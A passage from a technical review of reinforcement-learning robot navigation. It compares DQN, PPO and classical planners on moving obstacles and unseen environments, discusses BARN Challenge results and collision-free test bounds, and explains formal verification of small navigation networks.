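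A\*, a classical search algorithm, can plan the whole route in advance when the rotation is fixed. For random rotation, the classical method was UCT, which samples possible futures and searches among them. PPO was trained separately for each version. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs in which the robot could see the whole field.

| Motion | Method | Success | Average path, in steps | Computing time |
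|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A\* | 100% | 114 | 39 seconds before starting |
| Predictable | PPO | 85.3% | 135 | 0.003 seconds per decision |
| Random | UCT | 52.1% | 183 | 0.1 seconds per decision |
| Random | UCT | 75.6% | 199 | 1 second per decision |
| Random | PPO | 76.3% | 152 | 0.003 seconds per decision |

With predictable motion, PPO failed in about one run in seven on a task that A\* search solved every time. A\* planned using every hazard's future positions, information that few robots have. When the robot could detect only nearby hazards, A\* still succeeded in 96.4% of runs and PPO in 81.3%. But in a typical run under this limit, the slowest A\* replanning step took nearly 6 seconds, which is too long for a robot that cannot stop.

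When obstacles moved randomly, search no longer had an advantage. PPO's success rate was about the same as that of UCT with a full second per decision, since a difference of 0.7 percentage points over 1,000 runs could easily be chance. PPO did make decisions several hundred times faster, and its paths were about a quarter shorter. UCT is only one way to plan under uncertainty, and Iceland and colleagues acknowledge that other planners might do better.

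PPO did 9 points worse with random motion than with predictable motion. Hidden velocity is unlikely to be the cause, because in the random version each hazard's brightness in the image indicated its rotation rate. PPO probably did worse because even an accurate speed reading soon becomes outdated when motion is random. All the hazards moved in both versions, so the experiment doesn't measure the drop from static to moving obstacles. Both tests drew their scenes from the same generator as training.

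A DQN could use the same images and seven actions. It is uncertain whether it would match PPO, but it would have the same advantage in computing time because it also needs only one pass through a network to choose an action.

### Collisions that the success rate hides

A policy can collide more often among moving obstacles than among static ones and still succeed at least as often. For *IndustryNav*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated warehouses in which workers, forklifts and other robots either stand still or move. They ran the same routes under both conditions, which makes the comparison more controlled than most. The results below come from a version revised in October 2026.

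PPO's success rate fell only from 76.0% to 73.6% when the traffic moved, although its collisions and near misses increased. A\*, which had a full map, reached the goal every time in both settings. But the share of its forward steps that were blocked rose from 3.0% to 5.5%, and the share of camera frames with an obstacle dangerously close ahead rose from 0.3% to 10.0%. GPT-5.6-Terra, a general-purpose AI model that steered the robot from camera images, also succeeded about as often in both settings, but its share of blocked steps rose from 9.7% to 15.7%.

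This is because a collision does not end a run in these tests. The robot stops against the obstacle, tries something else and can still succeed. On one route, the PPO policy reached its goal in 15 steps despite a collision. In most of the DQN experiments described so far, the first contact ends the run, so the same behaviour would count as a failure.

The blocked-step figures count steps, whereas collision rates usually count episodes. A small change per step can become a large one per run. If a run has 40 forward steps and each is blocked independently of the others, about 30% of runs would be free of contact at a 3.0% chance per step, but only about 10% at a 5.5% chance. Real collisions tend to cluster, since a stuck robot may push against the same obstacle several times, so the true shares of contact-free runs are probably higher.

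This measurement problem does not depend on the learning algorithm. A DQN that scores equally well with static and moving obstacles may have learned to avoid both, or it may be colliding with the moving ones and continuing.

### What random actions would achieve

A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the test is. *Microrobot Vascular Parkour* (Yang, Sokolich and colleagues, 2025) used a DQN to help steer a magnetic robot, a few hundredths of a millimetre wide or less, that might one day carry drugs through blood vessels. Each obstacle has a safety zone around it. A planner steers the robot outside these zones, and the DQN takes over when the robot enters one. The DQN receives the relative positions and velocities of the four nearest obstacles, then either keeps the robot still or moves it in one of eight directions.

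In a simulated arena with 50 moving and 5 static obstacles, the DQN's success rate rose during training to an average of 70% to 80%, with peaks near 90%. Random actions succeeded 50% of the time. Success means leaving the safety zones without a collision, not reaching a goal. Random actions probably do so well because the robot starts each attempt at the edge of a zone and the obstacle may move away by itself.

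The DQN eliminated 40% to 60% of the failures that random actions would produce, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than a 75% success rate suggests. This reduction is also an average for a policy that received obstacle velocities, which the DQN drone did not.

The complete system did better. In a simulated crossing of the arena, the planner alone sometimes collided with fast obstacles. Adding the DQN eliminated those collisions, but so did adding a handwritten controller with two rules. The absence of collisions is therefore weak evidence for the learned policy in particular, although Yang and colleagues found that the DQN took shorter and smoother detours than the rules did. The DQN also coped better than the rules in a real channel with flowing liquid, without retraining.

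When Krishnan and colleagues removed the goal's position from the input of the drone policy trained in the empty arena, the drone still reached the goal in 42 of 100 flights there by wandering. This is a rough baseline, so the 91% for that arena should be compared with 42% rather than zero. The study gives no such baseline for moving obstacles, so it is hard to say how much skill the 61% represents.

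### Why the results differ

If obstacle speed were the main cause of failure, the robots facing the fastest obstacles relative to their own speed should have done worst. The table compares the studies in which both speeds are known, using the ratio of the fastest obstacle's speed to the robot's top speed (for the quadrotor, its average speed).

| Robot | Moving obstacles in training? | Speed ratio | Result |
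|---|---|---|---|
| DQN drone, trained in the empty arena | No | 0.5 | 32% success |
| DQN drone, trained with moving obstacles | Yes | 0.5 | 61% success |
| Quadrotor | No | 0.5 | First collision |
| HSR, PR2 and TIAGo | No | 0.75 | 50% to 88% success |
| DQN microrobot, without its planner | Yes | 0.8 | 70% to 80% success |
| Underwater vehicle | Yes | Up to 2.5 | 83% success, 1% collisions |

The results do not follow the ratio of obstacle speed to vehicle speed. The underwater vehicle collided least, even though some obstacles moved 2.5 times as fast as it could. The DQN drone was faster than every obstacle but still failed in 39% of flights after training with them. Speed matters within a single study, as the quadrotor's limit at 0.7 metres per second shows, but other differences between studies outweigh it.

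The largest difference is probably how much the learned policy has to infer. The underwater vehicle has a map, a forecast of where obstacles are going and a planner that keeps it away from them, while the drone's DQN has to infer everything from one depth image. The underwater PPO policy performed poorly without its teacher, which suggests that a map and a planner are not enough if the policy is poorly trained.

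How well a policy trained only on static obstacles handles moving ones depends largely on whether the clearance it learned is larger than the distance an obstacle can cover before the robot has passed. That would explain why the HSR coped with obstacles that moved 15 centimetres in a second, and why the quadrotor failed once its obstacles could cross the whole gap. The TIAGo's results show that it also matters whether the robot can move aside.

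Scoring explains some of the remaining disagreement. Waiting keeps a robot's collision rate low but reduces its success rate. If a robot can continue after a collision, its success rate stays high even though it is less safe. The results of *IndustryNav* and the underwater study would be quite different if each used the other's scoring rules.

A DQN like the TurtleBot's has most of the disadvantages in this list. It acts on a single set of distances, cannot move sideways, and its reward does not encourage more clearance than its training obstacles required. If it trained only on static obstacles, its performance drop among moving ones would probably be closer to the TIAGo's than to the HSR's. None of these studies tested such a robot. A test would need to run one fixed policy through the same scenes, first with still obstacles and then with moving ones, and count collisions separately from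 timeouts.

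## What tests in unseen environments show

Researchers test trained policies in unseen environments in two ways. A same-generator test uses new scenes from the program that produced the training scenes. A shift test uses scenes from a different distribution, such as scenes with larger, faster or more numerous obstacles. Shift tests are most informative when they change one thing at a time, because a failure after several changes has several possible causes.

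Tests that use new scenes from the same generator as the training scenes are easier to run. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen games, recommends training on 500 levels of each game and testing on other levels from the same generator. *Driver Dojo* (2022) applies the idea to simulated driving. In its experiments, a D3QN and other agents train on 100 or 10,000 road scenarios and are then tested on 2,000 new ones. Even with many scenes, a good score on such a test is not evidence of how an agent will handle scenes that the generator cannot produce, such as those with the larger pillars that Hao's robot arm hit.

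Two policies that score the same in their training environment can also perform very differently when that environment changes. In *Analysis and Improvement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, a master's thesis from the University of Vaasa, Wilson (2026) trained one policy with SAC and one with TD3 in a 10-metre-square arena with two obstacles, then tested both in four changed versions of the arena.

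| Test | SAC success | TD3 success |
|---|---|---|
| Training arena, static obstacles | 100% | 100% |
| Four static obstacles instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Arena 15 metres square | 100% | 0% |
| Obstacles moving twice as fast | 73% | 79% |
| Obstacles in new positions | 100% | 0% |

Nobody could have predicted from the first row that one policy would cope with new obstacle positions and the other would collide every time. The SAC policy succeeded in two of the changed arenas, but that does not make it safe in the one with two extra obstacles.

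### New obstacles on a familiar map

A learned policy can perform much worse in unseen environments even when the same generator produced the training and test environments. Zhang, Gu and Yang (2021), in *An Improved Algorithm of Robot Path Planning in Complex Environment*, trained a double DQN to plan routes on a 20-by-20-cell map. The network receives the whole map and moves the robot to one of the eight neighbouring cells at each step. Walls almost enclose the starting point, so the robot must first find its way out.

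To test whether the planner could adapt, Zhang and colleagues made 300 versions of the map, each with one to five extra obstacles on or near the route that an earlier network had learned. They trained the planner on 100 versions and tested it on the other 200. It solved 98% of the training maps and 79% of the new ones (158 of 200). Since it solved nearly all the training maps, few of the 300 can have been impossible, and most of the 19-point gap must come from weak generalization. The change between maps was also mild, because the walls, the start and the goal stayed the same in all 300 versions. A\* search finds a route on any such map that has one.

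In another experiment, the network trained on the original map alone and then had to reach the goal from each of 286 free cells, succeeding from 199. Half of the roughly 2,800 training episodes had begun at a random free cell, about five per cell on average, so these starting points were not really new. The network had found a good route from the standard starting point without learning the whole map, and a test from that point alone would not have shown this.

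### Five road intersections

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) reports the most complete test from this period of a DQN under conditions that differ from its training. The DQN decides when a simulated car should enter an intersection without traffic lights. It receives an overhead grid showing the position, heading and speed of every nearby car, so it does not have to infer their velocities. At each decision, the car either waits for one, two, four or eight steps of 0.2 seconds or goes, and once it goes it cannot stop.

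Isele and colleagues trained a separate DQN at each of five intersections and tested every DQN at all five. The car turns right at the first intersection, turns left at the second, turns left across two lanes at the third and goes straight across the fourth. The fifth is a six-lane crossing with much denser traffic. A run succeeds if the car gets across within 20 seconds without a collision, so the failures include time-outs. The table gives success rates in percent, with each DQN's score at its own intersection in bold.

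| Trained at | Right turn | Left turn | Two-lane left turn | Straight | Six lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | **99.0** | 87.7 | 70.1 | 87.2 | 58.7 |
| Left turn | 98.5 | **96.3** | 76.3 | 97.2 | 60.7 |
| Two-lane left turn | 81.1 | 76.8 | **91.7** | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| Straight | 98.1 | 95.1 | 74.5 | **97.6** | 62.4 |
| Six lanes | 74.1 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 69.9 | **78.5** |

The left-turn policy scored 96.3% on the task it was trained on, slightly higher when going straight, and 60.7% at the six-lane crossing. Part of this drop occurred because the six-lane crossing is harder. A DQN trained there for the same number of attempts scored 78.5%. By this comparison, about half of the left-turn policy's 36-point drop comes from the harder task and half from the unfamiliar setting. Studies that report only the drop, without results for a policy trained in the new setting, can't separate these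 two causes.

Of the five policies, the right-turn policy had the best score at its own training intersection, but it did worse than the left-turn policy at each of the other four. Training a DQN at the six-lane intersection, the hardest of the five, also did not prepare it for the easier ones, where it succeeded in only 66% to 75% of runs.

Isele and colleagues trained each of these DQNs on only 25,000 simulated attempts to prevent overfitting. With 250,000 attempts, a DQN reached 98.5% at the six-lane crossing. Some of the low scores in the table therefore reflect short training, but the experiment does not show whether longer training would have raised or lowered scores at unfamiliar intersections.

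The table also doesn't separate collisions from time-outs, though the difference matters for safety. At the six-lane crossing, a handwritten rule succeeded in 39.2% of runs and never collided. In the other runs, the car was still waiting when time ran out. The left-turn policy failed in 39.3% of runs at the same crossing, and those failures could be mostly collisions or mostly time-outs.

### A rule with no collisions

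The handwritten rule estimates the time until a collision with each approaching car and lets the waiting car go only if that time exceeds a threshold. Isele and colleagues compared it with DQNs in 10,000 test runs per intersection, testing each DQN at the intersection where it had trained. They did not test the DQNs at unfamiliar intersections in this comparison, but they did count collisions.

| Intersection | Rule, success | DQN, success | Rule, collisions | DQN, collisions |
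|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 99.61% | 99.96% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Left turn | 99.70% | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Two-lane left turn | 99.42% | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Straight | 99.91% | 99.78% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Six lanes | 39.20% | 98.46% | 0% | 0.84% |

The DQN was usually more successful than the rule but less safe. It had 84 collisions in 10,000 runs at the six-lane crossing and 7 in 40,000 runs elsewhere. A second DQN that could also speed up and brake while crossing had no collisions in the left turn, but collided in up to 0.47% of runs at the other simple intersections and 1.37% at the six-lane crossing.

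The rule had no collisions partly because Isele and colleagues tuned it, choosing the lowest threshold at each intersection that gave none. A lower threshold makes the rule faster but less safe, and at any given collision rate the DQN crossed sooner. Unlike a trained DQN, though, the rule has a threshold that an engineer can raise until the collisions stop.

The reward helps explain the remaining crashes. Its values are the same as in the earlier detour example, so waiting one more second (five steps) raises the expected return only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 0.45 percentage points. Isele and colleagues observed that the DQN tended to pass very close behind moving cars. They trace the few collisions to the coarse grid, which hides small differences in position. These small errors would have mattered less if the DQN had left a larger gap.

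Collisions were far more common when objects beside the road blocked the car's view. A DQN that could only wait or go, and so had no way to get the information it needed, collided in 28% to 37% of runs, depending on the length of the objects. One that could also creep forward to see more collided in 4% to 7%, while a creeping version of the rule had no collisions but timed out in 12% to 17%. Isele and colleagues also doubled the traffic and stopped the other cars from braking in these tests, so the blocked view accounts for only part of the increase. These DQNs had trained with blocked views, so the collisions were not failures to generalize.

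### A familiar obstacle on a familiar bend

A scene can be unfamiliar to a policy even if every part of it appeared in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020) used a simulated two-lane road, 4.7 kilometres long with 17 barricades, to train a PPO policy to drive like an experienced driver. They then tested it on a new, winding road with three arrangements of obstacles: one every 50 metres in alternating lanes, one about every 100 metres in a random lane, and random clusters of two to four.

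The car steered around obstacles on the new road but failed when they were on sharp bends. The training road had bends and barricades, but no barricades on sharp bends. Testing the car only on empty bends and on straight roads with obstacles would therefore have missed the fault. Emuna and colleagues give no failure rate, so the result clearly illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. A DQN trained on the same road would also have no examples of obstacles on sharp bends, so its Q-values for them would be extrapolations.

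Obstacles can also cause problems when they look like their surroundings. *Adaptability of Deep Q-Networks in Autonomous Driving* (2025) placed obstacles of varying size, shape, speed and colour on the track of a simple racing game. Red obstacles confused the DQN because the track's kerbs were also red. The DQN performed worse with smaller obstacles, which the study attributes to the network extracting too few features from them. Irregular shapes slowed learning, although the agent eventually reached the target reward.

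The study measures reward, not collisions. The remark about slower learning also implies that the agent trained with the altered obstacles. If so, the results show which obstacles are hard to learn to avoid, not how a DQN performs on unfamiliar ones. They are still useful for designing shift tests. Hao's arm, which could not detect the pillars, failed when they grew, but a robot that relies on a camera may have more trouble when obstacles shrink, and a test that only enlarges them would miss this.

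### When the weak point is the room

After the first experiments, Wilson trained a new SAC policy in stages, starting in a 10-metre arena with three obstacles and ending in a 50-metre arena with more and faster ones. The robot's inputs are readings from 24 lidar beams, its velocity, and the direction and distance of the goal. The tests below used the policy from the fifth stage, trained with three static obstacles and four moving at 1.2 metres per second.

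| Change from training | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 7 moving obstacles instead of 4 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Obstacles moving at 2 metres per second | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 6 static and 8 moving obstacles, at 2 metres per second | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Arena 70 metres square | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| Arena 15 metres square, with fewer and slower obstacles | 52.0% | 48.0% |

Extra obstacles and higher speeds hardly affected the policy's performance, but it failed in a small room with only two static and two moving obstacles. In further tests with the usual seven obstacles, the success rate was 18% in a 10-metre arena, 70% at 25 metres, 98% at 50, 86% at 70 and 36% at 100.

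Wilson attributes the failures in small arenas to the robot starting close to the walls with avoidance habits suited to a larger space. Crowding is another possible cause. The 50-metre arena has 357 square metres per obstacle with seven obstacles and 179 with the 14 in the fourth row, while the 15-metre arena has only 56. The smaller arena was therefore more crowded, even though it had fewer obstacles. Changing the arena's size changes the crowding, the distance to the walls and the length of the route all at once.

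In the 100-metre arena, the robot collided in 58% of runs even though obstacles were sparser than in any other test, so crowding cannot explain the collisions. Wilson attributes them to the longer route, which gives the robot more chances to hit something, but doubling a route with a collision risk of about 2% should raise the risk to only about 4%. A more likely cause is that the distance to the goal, one of the network's inputs, was larger than any it had received in training. A DQN with the same input would risk the same error.

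The policy was first trained in a 10-metre arena, where it succeeded in 81% of episodes at the time. The later 10-metre test had more and faster obstacles, so forgetting does not fully explain the fall to 18%. The result still shows that training in a condition does not guarantee good performance there later. Policies also differ in which changes make them fail, so a designer cannot identify the dangerous changes from another policy's results. Wilson's earlier SAC policy, trained only in the 10-metre arena, had no trouble at 15 metres but collided every time when two static obstacles were added.

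### Brief retraining on hard cases

Wilson trained the policy for a further 10,000 steps in each of three of the harder settings, and its success rate did not improve in any of them. With seven moving obstacles, it stayed at 97.5%. With obstacles moving at 2 metres per second, it fell from 99% to 95%. With five static obstacles and six moving ones at 1.6 metres per second, it fell from 97.5% to 86.5%, and collisions rose from 2.5% to 13.5%.

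Wilson attributes the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills. The term may not fit exactly, since the policy got worse in the same setting it had just practised. Ten thousand steps may have disrupted a good policy without being enough to find a better one. The DQNs in the Freeway experiments improved greatly with further training on new traffic, but they had 50 million frames of it. Wilson's policy also had little room to improve, as it already succeeded in at least 97.5% of runs in all three settings. Those settings did not include the 15-metre arena, where practice might have helped most.

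DQN and SAC both train on samples from a replay memory, so a DQN could suffer the same setback, especially if the memory starts empty and the first updates use only a few similar steps. A test result applies only to the network weights that were tested, so it no longer describes the policy after any retraining, however short.

### The BARN Challenge

The yearly BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) Challenge tests robots both on new courses generated the same way as the practice courses and under very different conditions. Teams program a wheeled robot with a lidar to cross dense obstacle courses without touching anything. They receive 300 simulated courses, each 5 metres square, and a program that generates more. The organisers score each entry on 50 new courses, with ten runs on each. A successful run scores the shortest possible time divided by the actual time, up to a limit of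 0.5, and a failed run scores zero.

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry of 2026 scored 0.4975 in simulation. No run can score more than 0.5, so this entry must have succeeded in at least 99.5% of its runs. For the finals, the organisers built three courses out of cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. Each of the four finalists had one run per course before any adjustment, and only 1 of these 12 runs succeeded. The team with the best simulation score failed all three of its runs. It then won the competition with 7 successes in 15 further runs, during which teams could adjust their settings.

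The finals differ from the simulation in many ways at once, including real sensors and longer, tighter courses, so the results cannot show which difference hurt performance. They do show that a system can score almost perfectly on new courses from a familiar generator and still perform poorly elsewhere. None of the four finalists used machine learning, so this weakness is not limited to learned policies.

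An earlier report with the same title, by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), shows that the winner of the four-team 2025 finals had scored only 0.3558 in simulation, while two teams it beat had scored 0.4873 and 0.4736. In 2026, by contrast, the top two teams in simulation also took the top two places in the finals.

The 2025 entries also ran in simulated scenes with moving obstacles, which did not count towards the ranking. One entry scored 0.4873 with static obstacles but 0.1042 with moving ones, and four of the eight entries scored zero with moving obstacles. The highest score, 0.1125, went to a system that used reinforcement learning. Most teams had not designed for moving obstacles, so these scores do not measure what their methods could achieve. The organisers have since dropped moving obstacles because so few teams worked on them, so future BARN scores will not measure how well systems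 avoid them.

Learned policies have done well in BARN before. The 2022 winner was based on a PPO policy designed for open spaces full of pedestrians, and it scored 0.2415 out of a possible 0.25. In *Autonomous Navigation Training with Dynamic Obstacles for Deployment in Highly Constrained Environments*, Meijer (2023) tested this policy and a simpler version of it, both trained among 34 moving pedestrians, on BARN's static courses. The simpler version, whose reward contained no expert knowledge about avoiding moving obstacles, scored higher, so extra guidance for one kind of obstacle may not help with another. A system trained by imitation won in 2024, but every finalist since has used classical methods, which Xiao and colleagues consider easier to adjust and debug in very tight spaces. Neither report describes a DQN entry.

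### What a test without collisions proves

Suppose a robot completes 100 runs without a collision. If each run carries the same risk p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A robot with a 2.95% chance of crashing on each run, or about one crash in 34 runs, would still have a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash.

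| Clean runs | Highest plausible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a collision, or about 47,000 if one occurs. In Isele and colleagues' left-turn test, the rule had no collisions in 10,000 runs and the DQN had one. The true rate could be as high as 0.03% for the rule and 0.047% for the DQN, so this test does not establish that either is safer. The evidence for the rule is stronger at the six-lane crossing, where the DQN had 84 collisions.

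The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A policy that always picks its top-rated action will behave identically every time the simulator puts everything in the same place, so 100 such runs provide no more information than one. Most scores in Wilson's first set of shift tests are exactly 0% or 100%, probably because the runs within each test followed nearly the same route. BARN's 500 runs cover only 50 courses. If an entry completed every run, the result would support an upper bound of about 6% on the share of new courses it fails, rather than the 0.6% that 500 independent runs would support.

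Choosing a policy by its test results also weakens the evidence. If Isele and colleagues picked the rule's threshold because it gave no collisions in these same runs, only new runs could confirm that result. *Air Learning* has the same problem because it selected the best of 15 drone networks.

The bound applies only to the system as tested, so a crash-free record with a safety filter switched on is no evidence about the policy alone. It also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. A car might crash into every obstacle on a sharp bend but never crash anywhere else. If 1% of test runs include such an obstacle, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include none and the test will record no crashes. If the generator never puts obstacles on sharp bends, even 30,000 crash-free runs will not reveal the fault, yet the car would crash on one real trip in ten if that many trips included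 an obstacle on a sharp bend.

An average collision rate hides the same problem when the dangerous condition is present but rare, so a separate rate for each condition is more useful. Measuring these rates takes far more runs. Five obstacle sizes, five speeds and five arena sizes make 125 combinations, and 30,000 runs of each add up to 3.75 million. At one minute per run, a single real robot would need about seven years.

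## Searching for failures with formal verification and stress tests

A fault that appears only under rare conditions can go undetected in thousands of random trials. A formal verifier searches for such faults directly. It takes the trained network, a range for each sensor reading and a description of the bad behaviour, then either finds readings within those ranges that trigger the behaviour or proves that none exist. Testing one point at a time cannot provide such a proof. Trying ten values for each of the TurtleBot's nine inputs would take a billion tests and could still miss a fault between those values.

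### How a verifier covers a whole region

A verifier calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network has one input, a distance x between 0 and 1, and the Q-value of driving forward exceeds that of turning by

lead = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2) − 0.3

The hidden units of many networks apply ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The robot drives forward if the lead is positive, so the verifier has to determine whether any x makes the lead positive.

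The first term is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so the lead is at most 0.7. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether the robot ever drives forward, because it combines x = 1 in the first term with x below 0.2 in the second. Cutting the range of x into 16 equal pieces and bounding the lead on each one gives a tighter result, because x varies only a little within a piece. The highest of these bounds is about −0.04. The pieces cover every value of x, so the lead is always negative and this robot never drives forward.

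Splitting into cases by whether each ReLU unit is active is often quicker. If x is at most 0.2, the second term is zero and the lead is x − 0.3, which is at most −0.1. If x is larger, the lead is exactly −0.1, so these two cases prove that the lead never exceeds −0.1.

The TurtleBot's network has 32 hidden units, each of which can be on or off, so there are up to 4.3 billion cases. Bounds let the verifier discard most of them in large groups. But *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

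### A query about an obstacle straight ahead

Amir and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to check whether their TurtleBot policies could drive into an obstacle when they had room to turn. Each check, or query, consists of conditions on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The seven lidar readings, from left to right, are x₀ to x₆ in metres. The direction of the goal is x₇ and its distance is x₈, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For an obstacle straight ahead, the input conditions are

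- 0.135 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.185 (an obstacle close ahead)
- 0.2 ≤ x₀, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅, x₆ ≤ 1 (free space to the sides)
- 0 ≤ x₇ ≤ 1 (the goal in any direction)
- 0.2 ≤ x₈ ≤ 1 (the goal not yet reached)

and the output condition is

Q(forward) > Q(left) and Q(forward) > Q(right)

The lidar sits in the middle of the robot, so no reading can be below 0.135. At a reading of 0.185 or less, driving forward leads to a collision within two steps. If any input meets all these conditions, the policy has a fault, and the verifier returns that input as an example. Two similar queries cover obstacles detected by the beams 30° to the left and right of centre.

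Amir and colleagues counted a violation only when the forward action scored higher than every other action by more than a set margin. For double DQN (DDQN), they chose a margin of 0.042 so that the gap between the two highest-scoring actions would exceed it on only about a quarter of ordinary steps. A policy that passes a query may therefore still drive into an obstacle if the forward action scores highest by a smaller amount.

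### What 780 successful policies had in common

Amir and colleagues kept the networks small, partly to make verification easier. Each hidden layer had 16 units and the policy chose among three actions, compared with 64 units and five actions in earlier work. They trained each of three algorithms from 52 random starting points and saved five versions of each policy at different stages of training. That gave 260 policies per algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

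| Fault | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives into an obstacle ahead to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives into an obstacle ahead to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of these three | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Can turn right and left forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 had at least one collision fault, including every DDQN policy. The success rate did not reveal these faults. Most of the collision queries took only seconds, while finding the same faults by chance might take thousands of trial runs.

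Checking for loops requires tracking the robot over several steps, which is difficult without a map because the next lidar readings are unknown. Amir and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by setting the turning angle equal to the angle between lidar beams. When the robot turns right by 30°, each old reading moves one place to the left, and only one reading is new. Two steps are enough to check whether the robot can alternate between left and right turns forever, and twelve are enough to check whether it can keep turning in one direction.

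The twelve-step queries were much harder, and many did not finish within the 12-hour limit. Among those that did, 44.8% found an endless circle for DDQN, compared with 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. But only 250 of the 520 DDQN queries finished, so the true share could be from 22% to 73%, depending on the results of the other 270. PPO had far fewer unfinished queries, and its true share lies between 11% and 24%.

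Only two policies passed all six queries, both trained with PPO. One could drive forward with an obstacle just over 42 centimetres ahead. The other never drove forward with an obstacle closer than 88 centimetres, so it may be unable to reach a goal near an obstacle.

Further training sometimes removed a good property, so a proof, like a test result, applies only to the version of the policy that was checked. Amir and colleagues looked for cases in which one version of a policy passed a full-circle query, which checks for endless turning rather than collisions, and a later version failed it. They counted 21 among the 52 DDQN families, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO. Each family had two such queries, one per direction, so the 21 cases may involve fewer than 21 families. Amir and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its limit on how much the policy can change in one update, which DDQN lacks.

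The team also ran faulty policies on a physical TurtleBot and observed the unwanted behaviour that the verifier had predicted. These runs confirm that some of the faults occur outside the simulator. The paper does not give the number of runs, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Why a cheaper search misses faults

A gradient attack is a faster way to look for violations. It starts from one set of readings, calculates how a small change in each would affect the outputs, and repeatedly shifts the readings in the direction that favours the bad action. Any violation it finds is real, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the region has none.

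Amir and colleagues ran such an attack on the three collision queries for every policy. The attack found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. For DDQN, the attack found only 405 of 765, so anyone relying on it alone would have missed almost half of the violations.

A stronger attack would probably have done better. This one started only from the middle of the region and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could not change any input by more than 0.4 and could not reach some goal directions.

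More recent results on aircraft suggest that good searches miss fewer violations but still miss some. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network scores five possible actions, much as a DQN does, but the action with the lowest score is chosen. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers settled all 186 standard queries about these networks, with 139 proofs and 47 violations. A deliberately simple entry that used gradients to look for violations found 38 of the 47. Another entry, which sampled inputs and then optimised the most promising ones without using the network's internal structure, found 42.

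### What a violation does and does not establish

A violation is an input that produces the wrong action. The robot may encounter that input rarely or never, so a policy can have a 96% success rate and still have a collision fault. For example, a policy that always turns away at half a metre will not normally get within 18.5 centimetres of a static obstacle, even if it would choose the wrong action there. Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can meet any combination of readings. That is a good reason to check them all, but it does not make them equally likely.

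The geometry of the query helps explain why so many faults went unnoticed in training. If a wide, flat wall directly faces the robot, the two beams beside the central one measure about 15% more than the central beam. For those beams to read at least 0.2, the wall must be at least 17.3 centimetres away. Walls therefore fit the query only between 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres, and most of the region corresponds to narrower obstacles, such as a post or the corner of a box. A policy can train almost entirely among walls and wide boxes, succeed nearly every time, and still have faults in this region that could matter when the robot meets unfamiliar obstacles.

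The same geometry limits what a pass can prove. The TurtleBot moves 5 centimetres at a time, so it can step from 20 centimetres to 15 in front of a wall. The query covers neither position, because the central reading is too high at 20 centimetres and the neighbouring readings are too low at 15. The two side queries don't apply either, because they require the central reading to be at least 0.2. A policy could therefore pass all three and still drive into a flat wall. An obstacle between two beams can also go unnoticed.

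These conditions are easy to extend to walls, but moving obstacles are a larger problem. The queries count turning on the spot as safe, which is true only if the obstacle is stationary. A person approaching at 1 metre per second would cover the last 5 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, and none of the TurtleBot's three actions would prevent contact.

### Measuring how much of a region is unsafe

Measuring how much of the region violations occupy can help address the objection that they may be rare. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) introduced two measures for this. The violation rate is the share of the region in which the policy chooses the wrong action, and the safe rate is the share in which it does not. Two policies that fail the same ordinary query can have very different rates, so a designer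 can use these rates to choose between them.

A verifier can calculate the violation rate exactly by splitting the region into pieces and checking each one for safe and unsafe inputs. If a piece contains both, the verifier cuts it in two and repeats the checks until every piece contains only one kind. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on a network with two inputs. At a resolution of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs are unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7%.

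Exact counting soon becomes impractical because it needs many verifier runs, each of which may be slow. The same paper therefore proposes an approximate method that repeatedly splits the region and keeps one part at random, then counts the violations only in the small piece that remains. It scales up this count to get a lower bound on the true violation rate that holds with a known probability.

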